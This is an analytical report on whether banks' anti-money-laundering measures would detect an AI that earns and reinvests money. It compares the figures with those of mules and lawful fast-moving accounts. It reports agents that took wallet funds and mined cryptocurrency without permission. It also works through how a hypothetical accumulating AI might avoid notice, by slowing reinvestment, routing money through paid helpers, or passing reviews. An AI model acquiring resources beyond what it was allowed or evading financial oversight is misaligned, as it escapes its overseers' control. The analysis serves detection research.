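A typical client might arrange for $1,000 to leave their bank account after each payday. The software invests the money in the chosen proportions, usually within a few days, and may use dividends to buy more of the same funds. It also rebalances the portfolio when prices change. For example, a client wants 60% of a $50,000 portfolio in shares and 40% in bonds. If the shares rise by 10%, they are worth $33,000 of a $53,000 portfolio, so the software sells $1,200 of them and buys bonds to restore the 60/40 split.

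Some robo-advisers also sell investments that have lost value to reduce the client's tax bill. The *General Disclosures* of Wealthfront, a large American robo-adviser, warn that these strategies may lead to "high levels of trading". But this trading stays inside the account. If the client deposits $1,000 in a month and withdraws nothing, the pass-through ratio and turnover are both 0, even if the cash was invested within a day. The client's bank sees $1,000 leave soon after payday, as it would with a rent payment.

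Money seems to leave such accounts slowly, though the published evidence is weaker than it looks. Wealthfront's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2025) reports that the company kept about 95% of its clients in each of the two previous financial years. But it counts a client as lost only after all of their accounts have been empty for 45 days, so someone who withdrew all but $1 would still count as a client.

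Wealthfront (2026) also reports net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) of $6.7 billion for the year to January 2026, but in these results the company does not give the two totals needed to calculate a pass-through ratio. The net figure would be the same if clients had deposited $8 billion and withdrawn $1.3 billion, a ratio of 0.16, or deposited $67 billion and withdrawn $60.3 billion, a ratio of 0.9.

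In the last three months of that year, clients withdrew $360 million more than they deposited, so the company-wide ratio was above 1. Investment accounts still gained money, partly through transfers from clients' cash accounts, so the net withdrawals came from the cash accounts. These hold almost half of the $94.1 billion that clients keep with Wealthfront, and people presumably use them more like ordinary bank accounts. A bank or broker should not assume that money at a robo-adviser stays there for years.

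The measures here also depend on which accounts are counted together. Wealthfront recently introduced automatic transfers of dividends from clients' investment accounts to their cash accounts. If the investment account is measured separately, these transfers appear as a regular outflow, although the client still owns the money. Wealthfront also moves clients' cash to partner banks, which presumably receive it in bulk and so would see the company's transfers rather than each saver's.

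### Money that comes and goes without trading

Brokers can see both the payments and the trades in an account. *Regulatory Notice 19-18*, published in May 2019 by FINRA, the body that supervises American brokerage firms, lists 97 warning signs of money laundering. One is a customer using an account for payments or outgoing wires "with little or no securities activities".

| Account over one month | Deposits | Securities bought | Sent to others |
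|---|---|---|---|
| Used as a conduit | $50,000 | None | $50,000 |
| Trading bot | None | $105 million | None |
| Robo-adviser client | $1,000 | $1,000, plus any rebalancing | None |

FINRA's sign immediately separates the conduit from the other two. A broker who counted trades as payments would instead find the bot by far the most suspicious. The sign works because a brokerage account has an obvious purpose. No equivalent sign exists for current accounts, because people open them to receive money and pay it out.

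Several other signs on the list describe speed or the pass-through ratio in words:

- The customer deposits money and immediately asks the firm to send it to a third party or another firm, with no apparent business purpose.
- Money enters the account and leaves it in the same or nearly the same amounts, especially if it comes from and goes to high-risk countries.
- Many small deposits leave almost immediately, much as in the bank examiners' list. FINRA says this may indicate a Ponzi scheme or funnelling.

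Like the examiners, FINRA leaves each firm to choose its own thresholds.

A launderer could get past a test for missing trades by buying and selling a popular fund before wiring the money out. The list partly covers this by including trades with no discernible purpose, trades arranged in advance, and customers who repeatedly deposit shares, sell them immediately and send the proceeds elsewhere. Trading makes an account that money moves through quickly less suspicious, but a broker still has to check whether the trades make sense.

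### Payroll firms and payment processors

Of all lawful accounts, those of firms that handle other people's money look most like a money mule's. A payroll firm, for example, might collect $200,000 from an employer at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and pay it to 80 employees at 9 a.m. on Friday. If this happens twice in 30 days, the firm's account has a turnover of 15, a dwell time of two days and a pass-through ratio of 1. The firm bills the employer separately, so none of the money in the account is its own.

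A payment processor works the other way round, collecting from many people and paying a few. Suppose it receives $100,000 a day from shoppers, holds the money for a day, then sends $97,000 to the shops and moves its $3,000 fee to another of its accounts. Its turnover over 30 days is about 30, and it passes on 97% of what it receives. The mule who kept a 10% cut passed on only 90%, so judged by pass-through ratio, the processor looks more like a conduit than the mule.

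Measuring across a wider set of accounts and investments does not help distinguish a payroll firm or payment processor from a money mule. A swept subsidiary's money stays within the same group, and a robo-adviser's client still owns the investments, but payroll firms and processors receive money from one set of people and pay it to another. With instant payments, they could do so within minutes. Unlike a mule's payers, theirs know where their money is going and why, but no measure of speed can detect this.

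### How a bank clears a fast account

Under the Treasury rule that FINRA's notice summarises, a broker must report unusual activity if it has examined the facts and "knows of no reasonable explanation". Banks work to a similar standard, so clearing an account that moves money quickly of suspicion mostly means finding an explanation and checking that it is true.

The bank usually starts with what the customer said when opening the account. A company that said it was a payroll firm and expected to pay thousands of people a month has explained its turnover in advance. FINRA's warning signs include reluctance to describe a business or its expected activity, and activity out of proportion to the stated business. But anyone can claim to be a payment processor, so the bank needs evidence such as a licence, contracts or a list of clients.

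Comparing the account with similar customers also helps, provided the bank chooses the right group. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an alert explanation written by OCBC's language model. The customer had received money from 97 different people or firms in 180 days and sent money to nine countries. The explanation described both numbers as higher than typical, and the analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule. A payment processor, by contrast, would usually have far more than 97 payers in six months.

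A long history does not clear an account either. Another of OCBC's alerts concerned a customer that had existed for more than 32 years and had five open accounts. Its activity had surged in the past week, and the analyst confirmed that this customer was also a mule. Comparing the customer's activity with its own past was more useful here than knowing its age, because a company that sweeps its accounts every evening has no such surge.

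A large number of payments doesn't mean much either. Ahmad and Deodhar found that the median mule account in the Indian bank data had 1,196 transactions in its visible history, compared with 1,987 for other accounts. The two groups' histories end at different points, so the gap may not be exact, but it gives a bank little reason to suspect an account just because it has many transactions.

The other parties to the payments are often more revealing. A sweep goes to the same master account every evening, and a payroll firm pays largely the same employees each month. A mule is more likely to send money to payees the account has never dealt with. FINRA's list of warning signs includes money that goes to a different institution from the one it came from, particularly in another country. By that standard, withdrawing money from a robo-adviser to the bank account that funded it gives little reason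 for suspicion.

Transfers between accounts of one owner are easy to recognise when both accounts are at the same bank. KeyBank can tag the activity in each shop's account with a code for its location. Transfers between subsidiaries are harder to recognise because the subsidiaries may be separate legal entities. DBS points out that sweeps between them create loans between the companies, which should be recorded in both companies' accounts. Even when accounts are related, FINRA lists excessive transfers between them as a warning sign if they have no apparent business purpose.

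#### Excluding known sweeps

Once a bank understands a sweep, it can exclude that sweep from its rules so that staff do not have to clear the same alert every week. In the hypothetical bank with 100 mules, the detector flagged 80 of them and 999 innocent accounts. If 500 of those innocent accounts were known zero-balance accounts, excluding them would raise precision from about 7% to 14% without missing any more mules.

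Excluding whole accounts is risky, though, because a dishonest employee could receive stolen money in a subsidiary's account and send it on before the evening sweep without triggering any rule. Excluding only the transfers to the master account would be safer. The subsidiary that receives $50,000 a day would then have a ratio of 0, and a $20,000 payment to a stranger would raise it to 0.4, making the misuse easier to see.

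This is harder to arrange for a payroll firm or a payment processor, because paying outsiders is their business. The bank could exclude payments to employees or shops it already knows about, but new ones join all the time, so the bank has to rely more on the firm's own checks of its clients.

#### How often these accounts cause false alarms

There seems to be no published figure for how many false alarms come from swept accounts, trading accounts, robo-advisers' clients or payroll firms. *CyberAId* (2026), a proposal for AI-based security software for financial firms, claims that electronic-money institutions have a "structural false-positive problem" with rule-based monitoring. It offers no measurement of its own, and its proposed software is meant to solve the problem.

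The experiments on money mules do not supply the missing evidence. MonLAD's controlled test, for example, left out many of the legitimate accounts that move money quickly, which are the ones a bank most needs to know about.

Banks could produce a figure by counting the alerts their staff have closed for each type of customer. The figure would understate how much these accounts resemble mule accounts, because a bank that had already excluded sweeps from alerting would have no sweep alerts to count.

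## What an accumulating AI's accounts would show

AI systems already use bank accounts, but banks have not published a count of the alerts these systems cause. The agents that banks and researchers have observed so far mostly spend small sums or act for a customer. None of these cases includes a month of bank statements for an AI that earns money and keeps it, so this section uses a hypothetical AI.

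### Agents inside customers' accounts

In October, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that large American banks were detecting AI agents from outside companies in customers' accounts. The banks had not approved these agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a password. This breaks most banks' rules, which require people to log in themselves. In other cases, agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills says that many of the incidents were just customers sharing their login details.

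Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from one that had "gone rogue" and got into the account. An agent with the right password looks much like the customer. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two speakers at a banking conference had warned in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

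These reports are weak evidence that AIs are acquiring money. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, did not say how many accounts or how much money was involved, and described no agent that sent money to its own account. Morgan Stanley denied seeing any rogue agents on its platforms. An action that looks independent could also be a clumsy attempt to do what the customer asked.

The banks reacted strongly all the same. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes three approaches:

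- **Citi** does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can give some approved services read-only access.
- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has settled who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
- **JPMorgan Chase** said it would block agents until its own protective tools are ready.

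BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports similar restrictions at some of Canada's largest banks.

Security is probably not the only motive. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI assistants could automatically move households' spare cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average American current account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half the three banks' combined earnings.

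An assistant that kept a customer's money in savings until bills were due would make it move through the current account very quickly. Suppose $3,000 in wages arrives and the assistant sends all of it to a savings account at another bank within minutes. Over the month it brings back $2,500 in parts, just before each bill is due. The current account receives $5,500 and pays out $5,500, so its pass-through ratio is 1 and its dwell time is a few minutes. The customer has saved $500, as they might have done without the assistant.

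### What agents pay for

Banks keep their records of these agents private, but some agents pay in cryptocurrency, where anyone can see the transfers. Many of these payments use x402, a protocol named after an old web status code, 402 "Payment Required". The agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as data, and the site replies with its price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

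In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 30 days in July and August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents each. The 16,892 buyers spent an average of $38 each.

Even these figures probably overstate how much agents buy from independent sellers. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier and longer period, September 2025 to June 2026, when Base recorded 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million. They grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, mainly by a shared funding source, and checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the payer's group.

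| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group that paid nobody else | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To a linked wallet, in a group that did pay some outsiders | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Only $187,861 demonstrably went from payers outside the seller's group to services listed in the main public catalogue. Independent purchases could total much more, since the catalogue does not include private services.

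Most of the payments that stayed inside a group cost their operators almost nothing, because the facilitators paid the fees. Operators also had a reason to make these payments, since public rankings count completed payments.

The largest receiving wallet belonged to an operator called lnpay. Its 337 linked wallets made 31.6 million payments into that hub, worth $415,765, and the hub returned $408,848 to the wallet that had funded them. The linked wallets were mostly circulating their own money, and only about $6,900 of the hub's receipts went elsewhere. Anyone who measured the hub alone would get a pass-through ratio of 0.98 and might mistake it for a conduit for other people's money.

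The grouping could still be wrong about ownership. A company that looks after wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account, so a shared source does not prove a shared owner. Ling and colleagues therefore treat the payments in the table's middle row as internal transfers but do not call them fake.

Speed and automation did little to distinguish real customers from these operators, because a genuine AI agent also pays automatically, frequently, and in small identical amounts. The time of day was more useful. Among wallets with at least 50 payments, those that paid catalogue services and belonged to no known operator were much busier at some hours than others, presumably because their agents worked when people asked them to. The wallets in the table's top row paid at a nearly even rate around the clock. An AI that nobody directs might do the same, but so would many simple scripts.

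Jin and colleagues did not group wallets in this way, so many of the 84,314 sellers they counted may not be separate businesses. It is also uncertain how many of the payers were AIs. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised by the same method. The blockchain does not record the exchange between agent and website, which happens elsewhere.

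Other measurements point to a small market. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that monthly activity on one x402 payment contract had fallen to 1,098 by August 2026, 0.5% of its peak. That contract is only one version of the system, and Jin and colleagues counted millions of payments elsewhere on Base in about the same period. Both studies still found that agents were moving very little money.

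### Do any of them earn money?

Trading would be an obvious way for an AI to support itself. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes IC3's survey of more than 1,900 projects. IC3 is an academic group that studies cryptocurrency (not the FBI complaint centre with the same initials). Most platforms that advertised AI agents gave no clear evidence that the agents traded autonomously, although investors valued the platforms' tokens at more than $3 billion in total.

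Jin and colleagues studied 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other AI systems. Between January and the start of August 2026, 445 of the wallets sent at least one transaction. About 15% of the 87,359 transactions were trades on exchanges, 23% were transfers, and more than half were impossible to classify. The researchers counted only what the wallets sent, so their results do not show whether any wallet took in more than it spent.

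A few AI systems have tried to obtain funds that nobody had given them. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app in June. The model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, and when it failed to get free ones, it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, and the model sought them only to finish its task.

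Supercar Blondie's *Rogue AI agent went off script to secretly mine cryptocurrency without permission* describes another agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency during testing without being told to. Mining turns computing power into money, so it is a possible source of income for an AI. A bank would have no record of it until someone sold the coins.

Both cases suggest that an AI may look for money when it needs some, which is one step toward accumulating it. Neither is an example of an accumulating AI, because neither agent is known to have reinvested what it obtained.

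### An AI that earns $2,000 a day

A hypothetical AI earns $2,000 a day by writing software for clients. It could hardly earn this much from x402 payments at present, because at 5.5 cents each it would need more than 36,000 a day, over 9% of all the payments Jin and colleagues counted. So its clients pay by bank transfer, and the money arrives at 10 a.m.

By 11 a.m. the AI has paid $600 to a cloud company for computing and sent the other $1,400 to a brokerage account, where it buys shares. Banks and brokers have to check a customer's identity, so the bank and brokerage accounts are presumably in the name of a person or a company, even though the AI controls them.

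If the $2,000 stays in the bank account for the full hour, the average balance over the day is about $83. In 30 days $60,000 leaves, so turnover is 720, five times that of the subsidiary whose account was emptied every evening and 360 times that of a worker who spends a monthly wage evenly. The dwell time is one hour and the pass-through ratio is 1.

The broker's records, by contrast, show $42,000 arriving over the same 30 days and nothing leaving, so the pass-through ratio is 0. The account looks like that of a customer who makes regular deposits and invests them.

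If someone could measure both accounts together and count the shares as money the AI still has, the transfers to the broker would no longer count as money out. The AI would have received $60,000 and paid $18,000 for computing, a ratio of 0.3, and its holdings would have grown by $42,000 before any return on the shares. The average holding over the month would be about $21,000, so turnover would fall from 720 to 0.85.

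The closest lawful match is a well-paid person who spends little and invests the rest of each paycheck. The woman who moved $4,000 of her $5,000 salary to her broker had a pass-through ratio of 0.98 at her bank and 0.18 across both accounts. A treasury sweep is also similar, since the surplus goes to the same destination every day and the owner keeps it.

### If the AI used the money differently

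The next table compares this AI with three others that earn the same income, and with a mule who receives $2,000 a day and keeps a tenth of it.

| What happens to the $2,000 | Ratio at the bank account | Ratio across all accounts | Added to holdings in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 on computing, $1,400 to the AI's broker | 1 | 0.3 | $42,000 |
| All of it on computing | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| $600 on computing, $1,400 left in the bank | 0.3 | 0.3 | $42,000 |
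| $600 on computing, $1,400 to the AI's broker through other people | 1 | 0.34 | $39,900 |
| Mule forwards $1,800 and saves the rest | 0.9 | 0.9 | $6,000 |

#### Spending everything on computing

An AI that spends all its income on computing has a pass-through ratio of 1. It resembles a young company that puts all its revenue into growth, but it also resembles a money mule. Including more of the AI's accounts in the calculation does not lower the ratio, because the money has gone to someone else.

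This AI may still be accumulating, in the form of a greater ability to do work. If the extra computing raised its income by 10% a month, it would be earning about $6,300 a day after a year. Its pass-through ratio would stay at 1 throughout, and only the size of its payments would show the growth. A mule's payments can also grow, for instance when a gang starts to trust the mule with larger sums.

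The result also depends on what the AI buys. Rented computing is gone once the AI has used it. If the AI bought its own servers, or paid the cloud company in advance, it would still own something of value at the end of the month. An accountant would count that among its holdings, like the broker's shares in the first example, and the ratio across everything it owned would be below 1 again. In each case, the bank would record the same payment to the same kind of supplier.

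#### Letting cash pile up

If the AI leaves its $1,400 a day in the bank, the bank can see the accumulation in its own records. Only the $600 for computing leaves quickly. The pass-through ratio is 0.3 and turnover is about 0.85, typical of someone saving much of their income.

Leaving $42,000 in a current account at one bank would be a poor strategy for an AI that wanted to grow. At the average rate, it would earn $42 a year, while the accounts that Albu mentions would pay about $1,400 to $2,100. The bank could also easily freeze all of it, and mules move money quickly because of the same risk.

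The AI could compromise by investing once a month. On the thirtieth day it would pay the usual $600 and send $42,000 to its broker, so that day's ratio would be 21.3. Someone who pays a house deposit from savings produces the same kind of jump. But if clients had paid the AI in many small amounts, its account would also look like that of a money mule who collects payments and forwards them all at once, though without the cash deposits at distant branches that FinCEN describes in a funnel account.

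#### Going through other people's accounts

An AI might pay people to move its money, perhaps to hide what it owned or because it could not open enough accounts. For example, it could send $200 a day to each of seven people, who would each keep $10 and forward $190 to the brokerage account within the hour.

Each helper's account now has a pass-through ratio of 0.95 and a dwell time of less than an hour, like a money mule's account. But money mules move criminal proceeds, so the helpers are not mules if the AI's earnings are lawful.

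The AI's own bank account would look like a small employer's, with seven regular payments to individuals and one to a supplier. The broker would receive money every day from seven people with no obvious connection to the account's owner, and might well ask why.

Across all the accounts, the only money that leaves is the $600 for computing and the helpers' $70. The ratio is therefore 0.34, and the AI still keeps almost two-thirds of its income. A bank could calculate this only if it knew that the transfers through all seven people ended up with the same owner.

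### Counting all the accounts

A money mule sends money out of an account quickly to pass it to someone else. An AI that invests its surplus also sends money out of its bank account quickly, but it does so to earn a return on money it still owns. The figures from the bank account alone are nearly the same in both cases.

The pass-through ratio across all of an owner's accounts distinguishes an accumulating AI from a money mule, because money that comes in and does not go out adds to the owner's holdings. If an AI's holdings grow by 70% of its income, excluding investment returns, the ratio must be 0.3, however quickly or often the AI moves money between its accounts. A mule who forwards 90% of what comes in has a ratio of at least 0.9, even after saving the entire cut.

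Turnover also differs greatly between the first AI and the mule. The AI's turnover across both accounts is 0.85 in the first month, 0.29 in the second and about 0.04 in the twelfth, because it spends the same $18,000 a month while its holdings rise to $504,000 by the end of the year. If the mule saves its whole cut, its turnover falls just as steeply but is about 21 times as high throughout: 18 in the first month, 6 in the second and 0.8 in the twelfth. Turnover in the AI's bank account alone is 720 every month, so it doesn't show that the AI is getting richer.

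The AI's accounts differ from a mule's, but not necessarily from those of the criminals who employ mules. If an investigator counted a gang's accounts together with those of its mules, the mules' transfers to the gang would be internal, like the AI's transfers to its broker. A gang that took $2,000 a day from victims, spent $600 and invested the rest would also have a ratio of 0.3.

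## Would rapid reinvestment be noticed?

To conclude that a bank would notice an accumulating AI by the speed of its money, one has to accept four claims:

1. The AI would reinvest its earnings quickly.
2. Quick reinvestment would give its accounts extreme figures for turnover, dwell time or pass-through ratio.
3. Few innocent accounts would have similar figures.
4. An alert would lead the bank to discover the AI.

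The argument depends on all four. The hypothetical AI that earns $2,000 a day is a favourable test case because it spends $600 on computing and sends the other $1,400 to its broker within an hour.

### What an AI would lose by waiting

Idle money earns little, and software can easily invest it at any hour. Many companies already sweep their spare cash into short-term investments every night for a small return, so an AI trying to gain more resources would probably do the same.

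But a short delay costs very little:

*cost of waiting ≈ amount × daily return × days idle*

At 4% a year, leaving $100,000 idle for three days forgoes about $33 in interest. A money mule who waits that long could lose the whole sum if the account is frozen. If the chance of a freeze is one in ten, the expected loss is $10,000, about 300 times the forgone interest. This is why a mule has to move money quickly and an AI with lawful earnings usually doesn't.

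This changes if the AI can earn much more than an ordinary investor. The table shows the cost of the three-day delay, and the monthly cost to the hypothetical AI of saving up its $1,400 a day and investing it all on the thirtieth day.

| Return on investment | $100,000 idle for three days | $1,400 a day, invested monthly instead of daily |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | $33 | $67 |
| 1% a day | About $3,000 | About $6,700 |

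Money that grew by 1% a day would grow nearly 38-fold in a year, so few investments can pay this much for long. An AI might find such returns at first, for example if a little more computing let it take on far more paid work. It would then have a good reason to reinvest quickly, but probably only until it had used up its best opportunities.

Fees can make waiting the better choice. If each transfer to the broker costs $5, daily transfers cost $150 a month. An AI earning 4% a year would save $145 in fees by investing monthly instead and lose only $67 in returns.

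The risk of losing access to its account might also lead an AI to avoid letting money build up for months, but it hardly explains moving the money within the hour. Several large banks now restrict outside agents, so leaving $42,000 in one place would be risky. A mule has to move each payment quickly because a complaint may follow, but an AI whose clients are satisfied has no such deadline. Its money is about as safe after a day as after an hour.

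The first claim is therefore a plausible description of what automated systems tend to do, but a weak prediction about an AI that had some reason to go slower, since it would lose so little by doing so.

### Extreme figures in one account

The hypothetical AI has a turnover of 720 at its bank and 0.85 across both accounts. A bank normally has only its own records, so it would calculate the extreme figure of 720.

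It would still have to calculate turnover, and many detectors measure something else. The "velocity" features that Zhang and colleagues describe at OCBC appear to measure changes in a customer's activity, so an AI with a steady income would score about 0.04, like any customer with steady habits. Even if its income grew by 10% a month, it would score only about 0.05. The AI's account fills and empties once a day, so MonLAD's hourly version would count at most one balanced state in any hour, as it would for someone who repays a credit card.

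The pass-through ratio is a better sign, since the AI's bank account has a ratio of 1. *JevRisk* (2026), which tests a language model on financial risk assessment, includes a flag for customers whose money in and money out differ by no more than 10% of money in. The two totals together must also exceed $1,242, the median for active customers, so that small accounts do not trigger the flag. An AI that received and sent $60,000 would meet both conditions if its payments were of the kinds the flag covers.

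Of all the customers in the data, 2.5% also had the flag, which would be 25,000 people at a bank with a million customers. Only about half of active customers exceed the median, so at least one in twenty of the accounts busy enough to qualify had the flag. The flag covers only cash, wires and e-mail transfers. Card purchases and wages paid by direct deposit presumably do not count, and including them would probably flag many more households that spend what they earn.

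The flag does not depend on how soon the money leaves. Requiring it to leave within an hour would exclude many of these customers, so the AI's short dwell time is more distinctive than its ratio, though how distinctive depends on the other customers.

### Which customers to compare

A bank cannot call a turnover of 720 extreme until it decides which accounts to compare it with. The table uses the earlier examples of lawful accounts and adds a subsidiary whose bank sweeps its account hourly during the day.

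| Account used for comparison | Turnover in 30 days | The AI's turnover relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who spends a monthly wage evenly | 2 | 360 times as high |
| Payroll firm that holds money for two days | 15 | 48 times as high |
| Payment processor that holds money for one day | 30 | 24 times as high |
| Subsidiary swept every evening | 144 | 5 times as high |
| Subsidiary swept every hour | 1,440 | Half as high |

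Money in the last account waits for half an hour on average, so the AI's money is slower.

Whether the AI's account stands out depends on how many accounts in its comparison group empty as quickly. Suppose 20 of a bank's 10,000 new personal accounts empty within an hour of every deposit, as do 600 of its 1,000 business accounts with sweeps. If the AI's account did the same, it would be in roughly the fastest 0.2% of the personal accounts but typical of the business accounts. If the bank put all 11,000 accounts in one group, 620 of them (5.6%) would empty this quickly, and a rule that flagged the fastest 5% could miss the AI's account.

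Other measures depend on the group too. *JevRisk* sets several thresholds at the 95th percentile of customers who use a particular kind of payment. One threshold is nine different senders of e-mail transfers. A freelance programmer with ten clients would exceed it, as would an AI doing the same work, but that number may be quite normal for the profession.

The FFIEC manual for US bank examiners lets each bank set its own criteria for expected activity. Examiners are told to find out how the bank set them, whether they are reasonable, and whether someone independent has validated the method. An archived edition lists what to compare unusual activity with, including a person's occupation and sources of money, or a company's type of business, size, location and target market.

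Much of this information comes from the customer, so the comparison depends partly on the customer's description. The third claim is quite likely to hold for a new personal account that supposedly receives wages, but it fails for a company that has told its bank to expect automatic transfers.

Rapid emptying could also become a weaker warning sign for personal accounts. If banks allowed AI assistants to move spare cash into savings, many honest customers' accounts would empty within minutes of payday. Banks' restrictions on these assistants keep such accounts rare.

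### One correct alert in 550

Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms if accumulating AIs were rare. The network model that Ahmad and Deodhar tested on Indian bank data found 90.3% of the mules and flagged 0.50% of the other accounts. Suppose it worked equally well on accumulating AIs, and that one account in 100,000 belonged to one. At a bank with a million accounts:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
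|---|---|---|
| Accumulating AIs | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | About 4,950 |

Only about one alert in 550 would be right. In the Indian test, about five in six were right, because mules held 2.6% of the accounts. OCBC's analysts, who can investigate about 100 cases a week, would need nearly a year to work through these alerts.

If only one account in a million belonged to an AI, one alert in about 5,500 would be correct. At the original rate of one in 100,000, the detector could flag only about one innocent account in 12,000 if one alert in ten were to be correct. That is about one-sixtieth of the false-alarm rate Ahmad and Deodhar measured.

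The assumption that the detector works as well on AIs as on mules is optimistic. The model was trained on confirmed mules, and Ahmad and Deodhar think it did well partly because it could use shared addresses and payees. An AI with its own clients and no accomplices might not share an address or payee with any other suspicious account. If the model detected only 30% of the AIs, about one alert in 1,650 would be correct.

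The bank's real mules would add to the alerts. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a mule, the detector would flag about 900 mule accounts, and one alert in 650 would concern an AI. Finding the mules would help the bank, but it would give staff even less reason to consider another explanation for an alert.

### What a reviewer could ask

A bank can start reviewing the AI's activity without a software alert. According to FFIEC, it can also learn of unusual activity from its employees or a police inquiry.

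According to another part of the FFIEC manual, banks must understand the "nature and purpose" of their relationship with a customer and, where the risk calls for it, keep information about a company's owners up to date. A reviewer could therefore ask for contracts, invoices, the names of the people who own the company and a reason for moving the money so quickly.

These questions are hard for a mule to answer because the job or business behind the deposits usually does not exist. The hypothetical AI writes software for real clients and has real invoices. "We invest spare cash every day" is a good explanation for its transfers, so truthful answers could clear the account of suspicion.

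Clearing the alert might even be the right decision by the bank's own standards. The reviewer is looking for crime, and the bank has no obvious reason to report lawful income that a customer spends on computing and shares. Company papers may not show who decides how to use the money, because they name the owner, who may have handed every decision to software.

Evidence that software sent the payments would not show whether a customer had directed them, since software also sends the payments in every treasury sweep. According to Mills, many banks cannot tell whether a customer is directing an agent's activity in an account.

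The reviewer would probably learn more from talking to the owner than from documents. The reviewer could ask whether the owner knows the clients, can stop a payment and can take the profits out. Someone who controls a trading program should be able to do all this. But a bank is unlikely to have this conversation for each of 550 alerts when nearly all of them concern ordinary customers.

A bank can also act without learning that an AI, rather than the customer, controls the account. If it sees an unapproved agent logging in, it can block the agent or close the account for breaking its rules. The AI would lose its account, but the bank would record the case as a customer sharing a password.

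### Pooling payment data

A reviewer at the AI's bank can see $1,400 leave for the broker every day, but not whether it stays there. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit. When a payment goes from one bank to another, both record its amount, time, direction, currency and format, but neither can see what else the account at the other bank does.

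They measured the effect with artificial payment records, dividing the banks into 4 to 32 groups that could not see one another's data. As the number of groups grew, the F1 scores of models each group trained alone fell close to zero.

Losavio and colleagues then trained a shared model without pooling the groups' records. Each group estimated an outside account's characteristics from all the payments it had exchanged with that account. Going from 4 groups to 32 lowered the F1 score by only 0.008 for one type of model and 0.028 for another, even though with 32 groups, each could see only about a quarter of an outside account's payments.

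Including the total number of payments the outside account had received and the total it had sent improved the results further. With these counts, the shared model often matched or beat one trained on all the data in one place. In a separate artificial test, adding random noise to protect customers' privacy left most of the benefit of sharing a count intact.

The same two numbers would be useful for the hypothetical AI. After a month, the brokerage account would have received 30 payments and sent none, so the money would be accumulating. A careful saver's account would look the same, so the counts could support an existing suspicion but would not justify a new one.

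#### Project Hertha

In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England studied a related question about a whole country's payments. They created artificial records of 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions at eight imaginary banks, then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. Rapid movement of funds was a risk factor in two of the ten types.

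Each bank could see everything about its own customers. The payment system had data on payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, plus a code for each account. Every detector flagged 1% of accounts.

Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this 12% improvement, or about five more of every hundred illicit accounts, "material, but small". The gain was larger for three types of scheme that the models had never seen, where the share found rose from 33% to 41%.

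These unseen schemes are the closest match for an accumulating AI, because no bank has confirmed examples of one to train on. The next table applies the results to a million accounts, ten of which belong to AIs, assuming that AIs are as easy to find as the unseen schemes.

| Method | Share of unseen schemes' accounts found | Alerts for each AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 33% | About 3,000 |
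| Banks with the payment system's scores | 41% | About 2,400 |
| Payment system looking for anomalies, without past examples | 5% | About 20,000 |

A bank that knew nothing about its target would have to use the anomaly detector. It found five times as many illicit accounts as random selection would have, but 92% to 95% of its alerts in the project were false. The other two methods did better because they had learned from other laundering schemes. An AI that earned money lawfully would presumably have less in common with those schemes than one kind of laundering has with another.

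Project Hertha also left out business accounts, so its artificial customers did not include swept subsidiaries or payroll firms. Including these would probably have produced more false alarms.

#### Other trials

BIS reports that an earlier project, Aurora, had larger gains, detecting up to three times as much complex laundering and reducing false positives by up to 80%. But Aurora compared newer methods on pooled data with the rules each bank uses on its own, while Hertha used equivalent models on both sides of its comparison. If pooling did remove 80% of the false alarms in the calculation based on the Indian data, about one alert in 110 would be right.

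Swift, which runs the network banks use to send each other payment messages, found that a jointly trained model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. This test used ten million artificial transactions. *Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World* (2026) cites a Japanese project that used real payments, in which training across five banks revealed fraud that the banks had missed on their own. The paper gives no figures for the amount of fraud found.

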